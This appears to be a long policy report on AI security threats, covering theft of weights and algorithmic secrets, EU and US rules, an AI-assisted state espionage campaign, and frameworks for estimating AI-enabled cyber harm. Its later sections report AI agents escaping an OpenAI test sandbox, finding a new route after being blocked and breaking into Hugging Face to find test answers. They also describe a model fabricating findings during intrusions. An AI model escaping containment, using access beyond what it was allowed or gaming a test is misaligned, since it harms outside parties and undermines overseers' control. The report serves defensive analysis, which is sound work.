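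Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes in the same nine categories, 38 from the earlier work and six new. Five of the new routes involve former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, or various kinds of surveillance. The sixth is data poisoning that makes a company's model leak information it contains.

The 20 experts consistently named human intelligence as the highest priority. They considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker, whereas the experts on weights had given all the human routes the lowest score for OC1 and OC2. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, since the later experts gave yes-or-no answers that the researchers converted to a five-point scale. The difference still makes sense, because an employee who steals weights has to get an enormous file past technical controls and presumably knows that it is theft, whereas one who explains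 a training trick to a friendly stranger at a conference moves no files, sets off no alarm and may not realise that the trick was secret.

An accidental leak and an attack can involve the same conversation. A researcher at a conference may let a secret slip to someone who soon forgets it, or to someone who came there to learn it. Training staff to recognise what is secret helps in both cases, but only someone thinking about attackers would ask why the stranger was so interested.

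Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions, be banned from remote work and possibly live on site.

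These rules would limit what a planted employee could learn, but also what honest researchers could learn from one another. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which the strictest compartments prevent.

Suppose a company's methods normally become three times as efficient each year, but strict compartments slow its research so that a year's progress takes 16 months. After two years its methods will be about five times as efficient as at the start, instead of nine times. A rival that kept up the normal pace would be well ahead without having stolen anything.

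No one has measured the real slowdown, and these experts were not ideally placed to estimate it. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, and most worked in security. Even so, they disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielded buildings essential against states, while some with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether these were necessary or good value.

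Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to protect a given idea from a given class of attacker. They don't try to settle which ideas deserve that protection. RAND's earlier work on weights is also conditional on the choice of attacker. Someone still has to decide which attackers a developer should be able to stop, and a developer that decides for itself has an obvious reason to choose the ones that are cheaper to stop.

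## Which attackers developers must plan for: the EU Code of Practice and company commitments

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must tell the regulator which attackers their security is meant to stop, but they still make most of that choice themselves. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out hackers working for a state, whom the code doesn't mention by name.

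### The security goal

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code on how to meet this and other duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the part on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

Under this chapter, each company defines a "security goal" stating which threat actors it intends to protect its models against. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and take into account the models' current and expected capabilities. A company whose models become more dangerous may therefore have to add attackers to its goal.

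Companies must plan for criminals and dishonest employees, and for a state only if they expect one to attack. The chapter also sets no standard for how reliably a company must stop the attackers it names. This gives companies a reason to name as few as they can justify, since a regulator can more easily show that a company missed an ambitious goal than that its goal was too modest. The main check is a separate duty to keep the risk from theft acceptable, and a company that left out an obvious attacker would have trouble showing that it had met this duty.

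A company is exempt from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for the weights, because a thief could get a better model for free, but it makes less sense for the training methods, which a competitor might still want.

### What the code requires

To meet its goal, a company has to keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and raise an alert if anyone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It also has to restrict entry to data centres and review at least every six months who has access to the weights. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective and phase in the measures as its models become more capable.

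To guard against insiders, Samwald and colleagues list background checks on people who might get access to the weights, training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and periodic tests of staff integrity. They also treat the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the company's systems, so companies have to run models in isolated environments. European regulators already have misbehaving models to consider. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases.

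Most of the listed measures would be familiar to any well-run security team. None requires a completely isolated network or the four independent layers of security that RAND recommends for defending against states. A company could probably adopt the whole list and still be closer to RAND's third security level than its fourth.

The company must report its goal and measures to the AI Office and explain how the measures meet the goal. Samwald and colleagues suggest RAND's study of model weights as one standard for comparison. The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, so it can ask why a company left an attacker out. But it may not see everything, because a company can redact whatever its country's national security laws require.

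### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). None of the six Chinese developers that US agencies accused of distillation is on the list.

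The AI Act applies to a company whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that its protection is adequate. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (AI Data Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

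The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their safety and security duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wouldn't say which companies had received requests. She said the Commission wanted to know how the companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.

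Checking the answers will be harder than collecting them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 staff. The most capable thieves often go undetected, so the Commission has to judge the defences themselves, and a clearly stated goal gives it a standard to judge them against.

### Attackers in and out of scope

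Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it doesn't plan for. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that once its models were capable enough to need its third safety level, ASL-3, non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model weights and states could do so only at significant expense.

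Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 promise by the time it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many victims with known techniques. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with similar resources. Days before applying the standard, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. The remaining promise about insiders covered only those without access to the systems that process the model's weights, although employees with that access are the best placed to steal the weights.

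Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of the policy as in force since 8 July, and the exclusions remain. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report described two attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: the sophisticated insider and a state using a new chain of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic now says that neither its own security nor any other leading developer's is good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

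Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on RAND's levels instead of its own list of attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for threat modelling and layered defences but doesn't specify which class of attacker those defences must stop. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI published another framework on 18 November 2026 for managing safety throughout a leading model's life.

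| Policy | Attackers to stop | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Non-state attackers; states, unless they accept significant expense | None by name |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders without access to the weights' systems, untargeted state programmes | States that target Anthropic, about ten groups with similar resources, sophisticated insiders |
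| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND's level 2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 if they greatly speed up AI research, level 4 if they automate it | Whoever is beyond the level chosen |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No class specified | None by name |

Of the three companies, OpenAI had committed to the least that an outsider could check. The lack of exclusions in its row doesn't mean it promised to stop every attacker.

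Anthropic does plan for states in its work on misuse safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past those safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays them for each one they report. It hoped this would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams looking for them too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal in October. But a state that stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards, so this work protects against states only while they have to use Anthropic's service.

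### California and New York

American state laws are vaguer about attackers than the EU code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. This covers every possible attacker, so a company doesn't have to specify which ones it plans for. California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that names a highly capable attacker takes on a legal risk it could avoid by staying vague.

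SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model to study it, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft, even if it noticed. The EU code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach of this kind.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 came closer to specifying an attacker, because it required protection against misuse and unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors". The governor signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

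### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Faisal adds that Reuters couldn't verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. She thinks a company needs to be well above that level to keep out a state as capable as China. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out that the main concern is theft of the models, not of users' conversations.

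Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but the real level could be lower as well as higher, since an outside reviewer can miss hidden weaknesses as well as secret defences. In its August report, Anthropic agrees with its critics on the most important point, which is that it can't yet stop the most capable states.

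Level 3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, so whether a company is at that level or just below it matters more for those attackers than for states. A company just below level 3 might also be vulnerable to an employee with a grievance.

Anthropic had excluded the states that would target it, so the report doesn't show that the company broke its promise about states. Anthropic might have fallen short on criminals or on the insiders its promise did cover, but a single overall rating can't show which measures were missing. OpenAI's performance is harder to compare with its promises because its 2025 framework didn't specify a class of attacker to defend against.

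Three months earlier, a much smaller attacker had got into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Claude to break in. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. The EU code recommends such programmes, and this one found a weakness before a hostile group could use it. Getting into a company's systems falls far short of getting its weights, but the break-in shows that a company can't concentrate on states and assume it has already dealt with everyone else.

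### Spies in the office

Ten days before its report on the reviews, the *Financial Times* described how technology companies were responding to state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the article. The cases included a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a data analysis company. The chief executive of Strider, which investigates state espionage, said that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider's business depends on customers believing this, but technology companies' spending suggests that they do believe it.

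OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to monitor its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

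These measures mostly protect against planted or recruited employees and against listening devices, the routes that RAND's experts on algorithmic secrets worried about most. They would do little to stop a remote attacker from breaking into a server. Hiring former spies shows that a company expects current spies to target it, but not that it is safe from them.

The EU code requires a company to plan for any attacker it expects. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned investors that state-backed actors might pressure its employees. After these disclosures, Anthropic would find it hard to argue to the AI Office that it doesn't expect a state to attack.

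### Whether a company should have to stop a state

Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach the standard that no developer yet meets. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more. She told the *Financial Times* that their security spending doesn't match what they say about risk, and that the government should require more of them.

The disagreement is partly about the trade-off between security and research speed. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow research, because researchers on an isolated network can't simply install a new software package, and those without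 access to a colleague's results may repeat the work.

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the chance of a theft this year is 20%, the developer can expect to lose 2.4 months of its lead. Stronger security might cut the chance to 5% but slow research enough to shorten the lead by two months. The expected loss is then 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 months, so the security isn't quite worth having. If the security instead cut the chance from 40% to 10%, the expected loss would fall from 4.8 months to 3, and the security would clearly be worth having. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of the chance of theft, and the services may not have one either.

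These sums include only the developer's lead. The best argument for Neuberger's position is that other people would suffer most of the harm if the thief used the model to attack hospitals or power stations, so a company that considers only its own interests will spend too little on security.

A requirement for every American developer would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of protecting weights. A developer that slows down to do so may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the requirement would remove that disadvantage among American developers. Google DeepMind similarly said in its framework that one company's security achieves much less if others don't match it. A state that can't get into one developer may steal a similar model from another. But an American requirement wouldn't slow down Chinese rivals, and the security measures would still slow American developers' research.

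The companies seem willing to accept some delay. InfoQ reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. However, a single postponement causes less delay than rules that slow down every project.

However much a company spends, it lacks some of what a state has, such as intercepted messages between foreign officials, or spies abroad who could learn that somebody has approached one of the company's engineers. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. RAND also thought that stopping the most capable attackers would probably require help from the national security community.

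That help would have drawbacks. A government that vets a company's staff and helps guard its servers could more easily take control of the weights. European regulators might also learn less, since the code lets companies redact what national security law protects. These are reasons to limit what the government can access, but a company still can't realistically defend itself alone against the most capable states.

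A government could share warnings and test a company's defences without having access to its systems. The company would still have to do most of what Rosen recommends, because isolating networks and restricting access are decisions about how its own researchers work. The need for government help at level 5 therefore does little to excuse a company that hasn't fully reached level 3.

### What an assessor can do with an exclusion

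A company that says which attackers it doesn't plan for gives an assessor better information than one that promises "strong security". If it excludes states, for example, the assessor shouldn't apply the company's general success rate to attacks by states.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals seriously try to steal a model this year, and they would succeed 1% of the time. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a state tries, and it would succeed half the time. The chance of theft is then 0.5% from criminals and 5% from the state, so the state accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk even though it is less likely to attack. An assessor who heard only that the company stops 99% of attacks, and applied that figure to both attackers, would estimate the total risk at about 0.6%.

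The exclusion also makes the company's claims testable, whereas a company that hasn't said which attackers it plans for can call every theft unusually sophisticated. If criminals steal Anthropic's weights using a well-known technique, its security has failed by its own standard. If a state steals them with new zero-days, the security may have worked as designed, and the mistake was to train or keep such a valuable model behind it. An investigator would recommend different changes in each case.

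Attackers learn something from the published exclusion, but probably not much. A state able to attack Anthropic can find out for itself that the company isn't ready, and the exclusion doesn't identify which server to try.

An assessor should also check whether the reason for an exclusion still holds. In 2025 Anthropic said it left out the most capable attackers because it expected further tests to show that its models would add little to the harm those attackers could already do. A state with its own weapons laboratories might have gained little from a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry. But in December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries that threaten widely used encryption. A model that can make such discoveries could be very valuable even to a state with excellent codebreakers, and would give it a much stronger reason to attack.

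## Attackers who use AI: the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

A developer choosing which attackers to plan for has to estimate what each of them can do. RAND's capacity classes start from the people, time and money behind an operation, but these become a poorer guide once software does much of the work. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure, object to sorting threats only by type of attacker, such as state or criminal. This sorting helps with setting priorities, they write, but it overlooks how AI changes what an attacker can do. The best-known example of such a change is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025.

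### What the model did and what people decided

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and alerted victims and the authorities.

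Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in and the choice of which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result.

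If people do only 10–20% of the work, and their time is what limits the number of operations, the same staff can run five to ten times as many. At best, a group of ten people, the size of an OC3 operation in RAND's classification, could then do the work of the 100 people in an OC4 operation, though it would lack a state's powers.

The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. If one reported finding in five is genuine and each takes 20 minutes to check, an operator spends an average of 100 minutes checking for every genuine finding. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

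### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish technical indicators, the traces that let other defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Outside researchers therefore can't check who was responsible, how many intrusions succeeded or how much of the work Claude did. Only Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, but it couldn't see what the group did with other tools or models.

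The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted tactical work. A model that sends thousands of requests will account for most of the actions, even if a few human decisions mattered more. Anthropic points to the pace of the operation, which peaked at several actions per second. That pace shows the operation was automated, but ordinary scanning software has worked at such speeds for decades, so it doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the model.

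The group relied mostly on publicly available security tools rather than new malware. Anthropic says the new element was how much of an intrusion the model could carry out and coordinate. It concludes that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this campaign is weak evidence for it, since Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Insurance Day, writing about a later Claude model, argued that such systems matter because they leave less time to respond to familiar attacks, not because they make new kinds possible.

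If "a handful" means five, the group broke into about one in six of its targets. Nobody knows how many it would have breached without Claude, so the campaign doesn't show how much difference AI made. An assessor needs an estimate of what attackers could do before they had AI, and two published methods provide one.

### Google DeepMind's method: which stages are costly

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, look at what each stage of an attack costs. If only well-funded groups can afford a stage, an AI model that makes it cheap will let many more attackers carry it out, while making an already cheap stage cheaper changes little.

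The Google DeepMind team first assembled a set of typical attacks, which it compares to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. It drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of past incidents. The second step is to find each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that take a large share of the resources. The third is to design tests of whether AI can do the work at those stages, and the last is to run the tests on a model and estimate how much it could reduce the resources the attack requires.

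To find the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, assuming a typical Google expert would do the work at $500,000 a year. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
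|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious program or message | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make it run | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Sends it instructions from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or destroys what they came for | 5 | 18% |

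On these averages, an attack would still cost 64% as much as before if AI made weaponization free. Cutting the costs of weaponization and reconnaissance by 90% each would roughly halve the total.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 30% of the malware tasks but only 6% of the tasks that involved exploiting flaws. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers a breakthrough. Their conclusion may well have been right about that model in March 2025, but about six months later GTG-1002 was using another company's model to break into real networks.

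The cost estimates are less likely to go out of date than the test scores, but they have problems too. One attack can dominate an average. The final stage cost $525,000 on average with the SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it. The experts also looked only at attacks with a very large impact, so they may have missed bottlenecks at other stages, where failed attackers got stuck. Test scores are also hard to convert into cost savings, because a model that solves 30% of malware tasks doesn't necessarily make malware 30% cheaper.

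When beef becomes expensive, people buy more chicken, so an inflation measure based on a fixed basket of goods misstates what they spend. Attackers can likewise switch to whichever attacks AI has made easiest, and a fixed set of attacks would then understate how much AI helps them. Rodriguez and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation and plan to keep updating the set.

### SaferAI's method: how much more harm

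A team led by the organisation SaferAI tried to estimate the harm in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate it as

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If AI raised each factor in this formula by 20%, the harm would slightly more than double. The method has six steps.

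1. Choose scenarios, each with a class of attacker from RAND's scale, a type of victim and a method of attack.
2. Break each attack into the steps that must all succeed.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers without AI, from public data and past cases.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
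6. Combine the answers by drawing many random values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for the total harm.

Nine human experts made the estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

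With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by the most capable states. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which fits the false findings that GTG-1002 had to deal with.

Murray and colleagues also give a less interesting reason for the fall. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI and left out rare, very large losses. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $50 million one time in ten, so the average is $5.9 million. An expert who thinks AI will double the usual loss but forgets the rare disaster will put the average at $2 million. AI then seems to reduce the harm, even though the expert expects AI to increase it.

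The simulated experts also differed from the human ones on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were close, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their figures, and SaferAI hasn't yet compared the models with records of real incidents.

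The models also leave out how attackers and defenders react to profits and losses. In a comment on SaferAI's summary, a reader named Fabien pointed out that attacks might rise sharply if they became very profitable, and that defenders who lost enough money would improve their security. Fabien would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that estimating each factor separately shows where the risk comes from, but agreed that leaving out these reactions was probably the biggest drawback.

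How attackers and victims react to AI can matter as much as its direct effect. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the harm estimated by SaferAI's formula doubles. If the higher profits then attract 50% more attackers, the estimate rises to three times its original level. If victims respond by halving the chance of success, it falls to 50% above that level. The National Research Council had made a similar criticism of the fixed probabilities in the bioterrorism assessment. With SaferAI's formula, analysts can at least see which numbers to change, whereas an expert's single figure for total damage may include assumptions about reactions that nobody else can check.

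### How fast the estimates went out of date

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the difficulty of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply task length by eight and the faster one by about 34. An assessor who used the November estimate to forecast two years ahead could therefore be wrong by a factor of about four, even without accounting for the newer models.

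The trend is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and had only six tasks of eight hours or more. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, which makes the newest models look weaker than they are. But other tests show the same trend. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

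AISI also runs simulated company networks for models to attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that the networks had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the result applies to someone who has stolen the weights or found a way past the safeguards, rather than to an ordinary customer.

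The UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that this progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* (2026), the agency considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. That would include SaferAI's estimates for "current" AI, which were then only a year old.

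Evidence from real attacks is thinner. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions that suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. The consultancy gives few details and uses the case to argue for more American investment in AI for attack and defence. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* cites a July report by the security company Sysdig on a ransomware operation that ran from scouting the target to destroying data without a human operator.

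Resilience, a cyber insurer, found that its customers' losses in the first half of 2026 still resulted from human error, and that AI had mainly made phishing and similar tricks more effective. This is useful evidence about ordinary crime but weak evidence about espionage, because victims who don't know their files have been copied don't make claims.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems. AISI tried several leading models on a test version of its systems, and each model found weaknesses worth fixing. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 campaign.

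Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the owner fixes it. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a security update, and attackers used to need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is now exposed for 12 days, even if a defender's AI found the flaw first. Such a company might benefit most from using AI to test and install updates faster.

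Defenders also need access to the models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that unequal access to the strongest models makes it harder to secure software. Wider access would help attackers too, unless the developer can tell them from defenders. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

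### The Hugging Face intrusion: no human attacker

On 11 July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the intruder out two days later, told the police, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models had escaped from a test and were looking for the answers to it.

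According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on these models got out through a previously unknown flaw in internal software. They guessed that Hugging Face might have material relevant to their tasks, and got in using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had exposed online. They reached internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

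| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI to agents misusing an internal server; staff on call advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server, and switches it off |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet by a different route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
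| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces it, tells Hugging Face and goes public |

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He said the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

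This case doesn't fit the usual division between accidents and attacks. It was an accident for OpenAI, and there was no adversary in the usual sense, because no person or organisation was trying to break into Hugging Face. But after OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another, as a blocked attacker might. The DHS lexicon reserves the term "adaptive risk" for people, so it has no category for this case.

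There is no public evidence that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, so if that is what intent means in RAND's formula, the formula would put the threat at zero. An assessor would do better to ask what the agents were trying to achieve and who had something that would help. The agents needed answers, and Hugging Face seemed likely to have them. OpenAI's report shows that an agent in training had already searched Hugging Face for a missing file in May, using a login token it had found exposed online. Someone at OpenAI who knew this could have named the likely target two months in advance, but Hugging Face had no way of knowing.

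The incentive came from the task, and OpenAI could change it because it chose the test and how to score it, whereas a spy's government decides what the spy is looking for. OpenAI can check how an agent reached an answer and give no credit for a stolen one. It can also avoid setting tasks that have no honest solution. In another case in May, an agent tried to break into the internal server after OpenAI had unintentionally given it a task that it couldn't complete without internet access.

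The number of such incidents depends on how many agents are running, not on how many people have a motive. If one test run in 1,000 goes this wrong, a developer that does 10,000 runs can expect ten incidents. AISI had a similar problem when it compared two test networks, using seven models in 122 runs, and agents in a few runs acted against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector.

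Deterrence works differently too. A criminal may give up an attack for fear of prison, and a state may worry about sanctions. There is no evidence that the prospect of a police investigation affected OpenAI's agents, which had no money or freedom to lose. But OpenAI has customers and a reputation, and could face lawsuits, so penalties can still work, though only by making the developer contain its models better before a test starts. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted internet access and could monitor the agents as they worked.

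A penalty also depends on finding the developer. Hugging Face didn't know where the intruder came from until OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests. A state caught using AI agents could claim that they had escaped from a test, and records of what the agents did might not show whether anyone had told them to do it. Investigators still don't know who directed the AI agent that published malicious models on Hugging Face in November. Hugging Face had to make the same repairs whoever was responsible, but it needed to know the source to judge whether the intruder would return, because OpenAI could stop its tests but a spy would probably try again.

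## The common threat-modelling frameworks, applied to two incidents

Most security teams start a threat model from a published framework, which gives them a question to ask about the system and names for the answers. Five frameworks are common in AI security, and two of them are older than any modern language model. This section applies them to one attack that worked through the model (EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot) and one that worked through ordinary software (the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM).

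### STRIDE: what can go wrong at each part?

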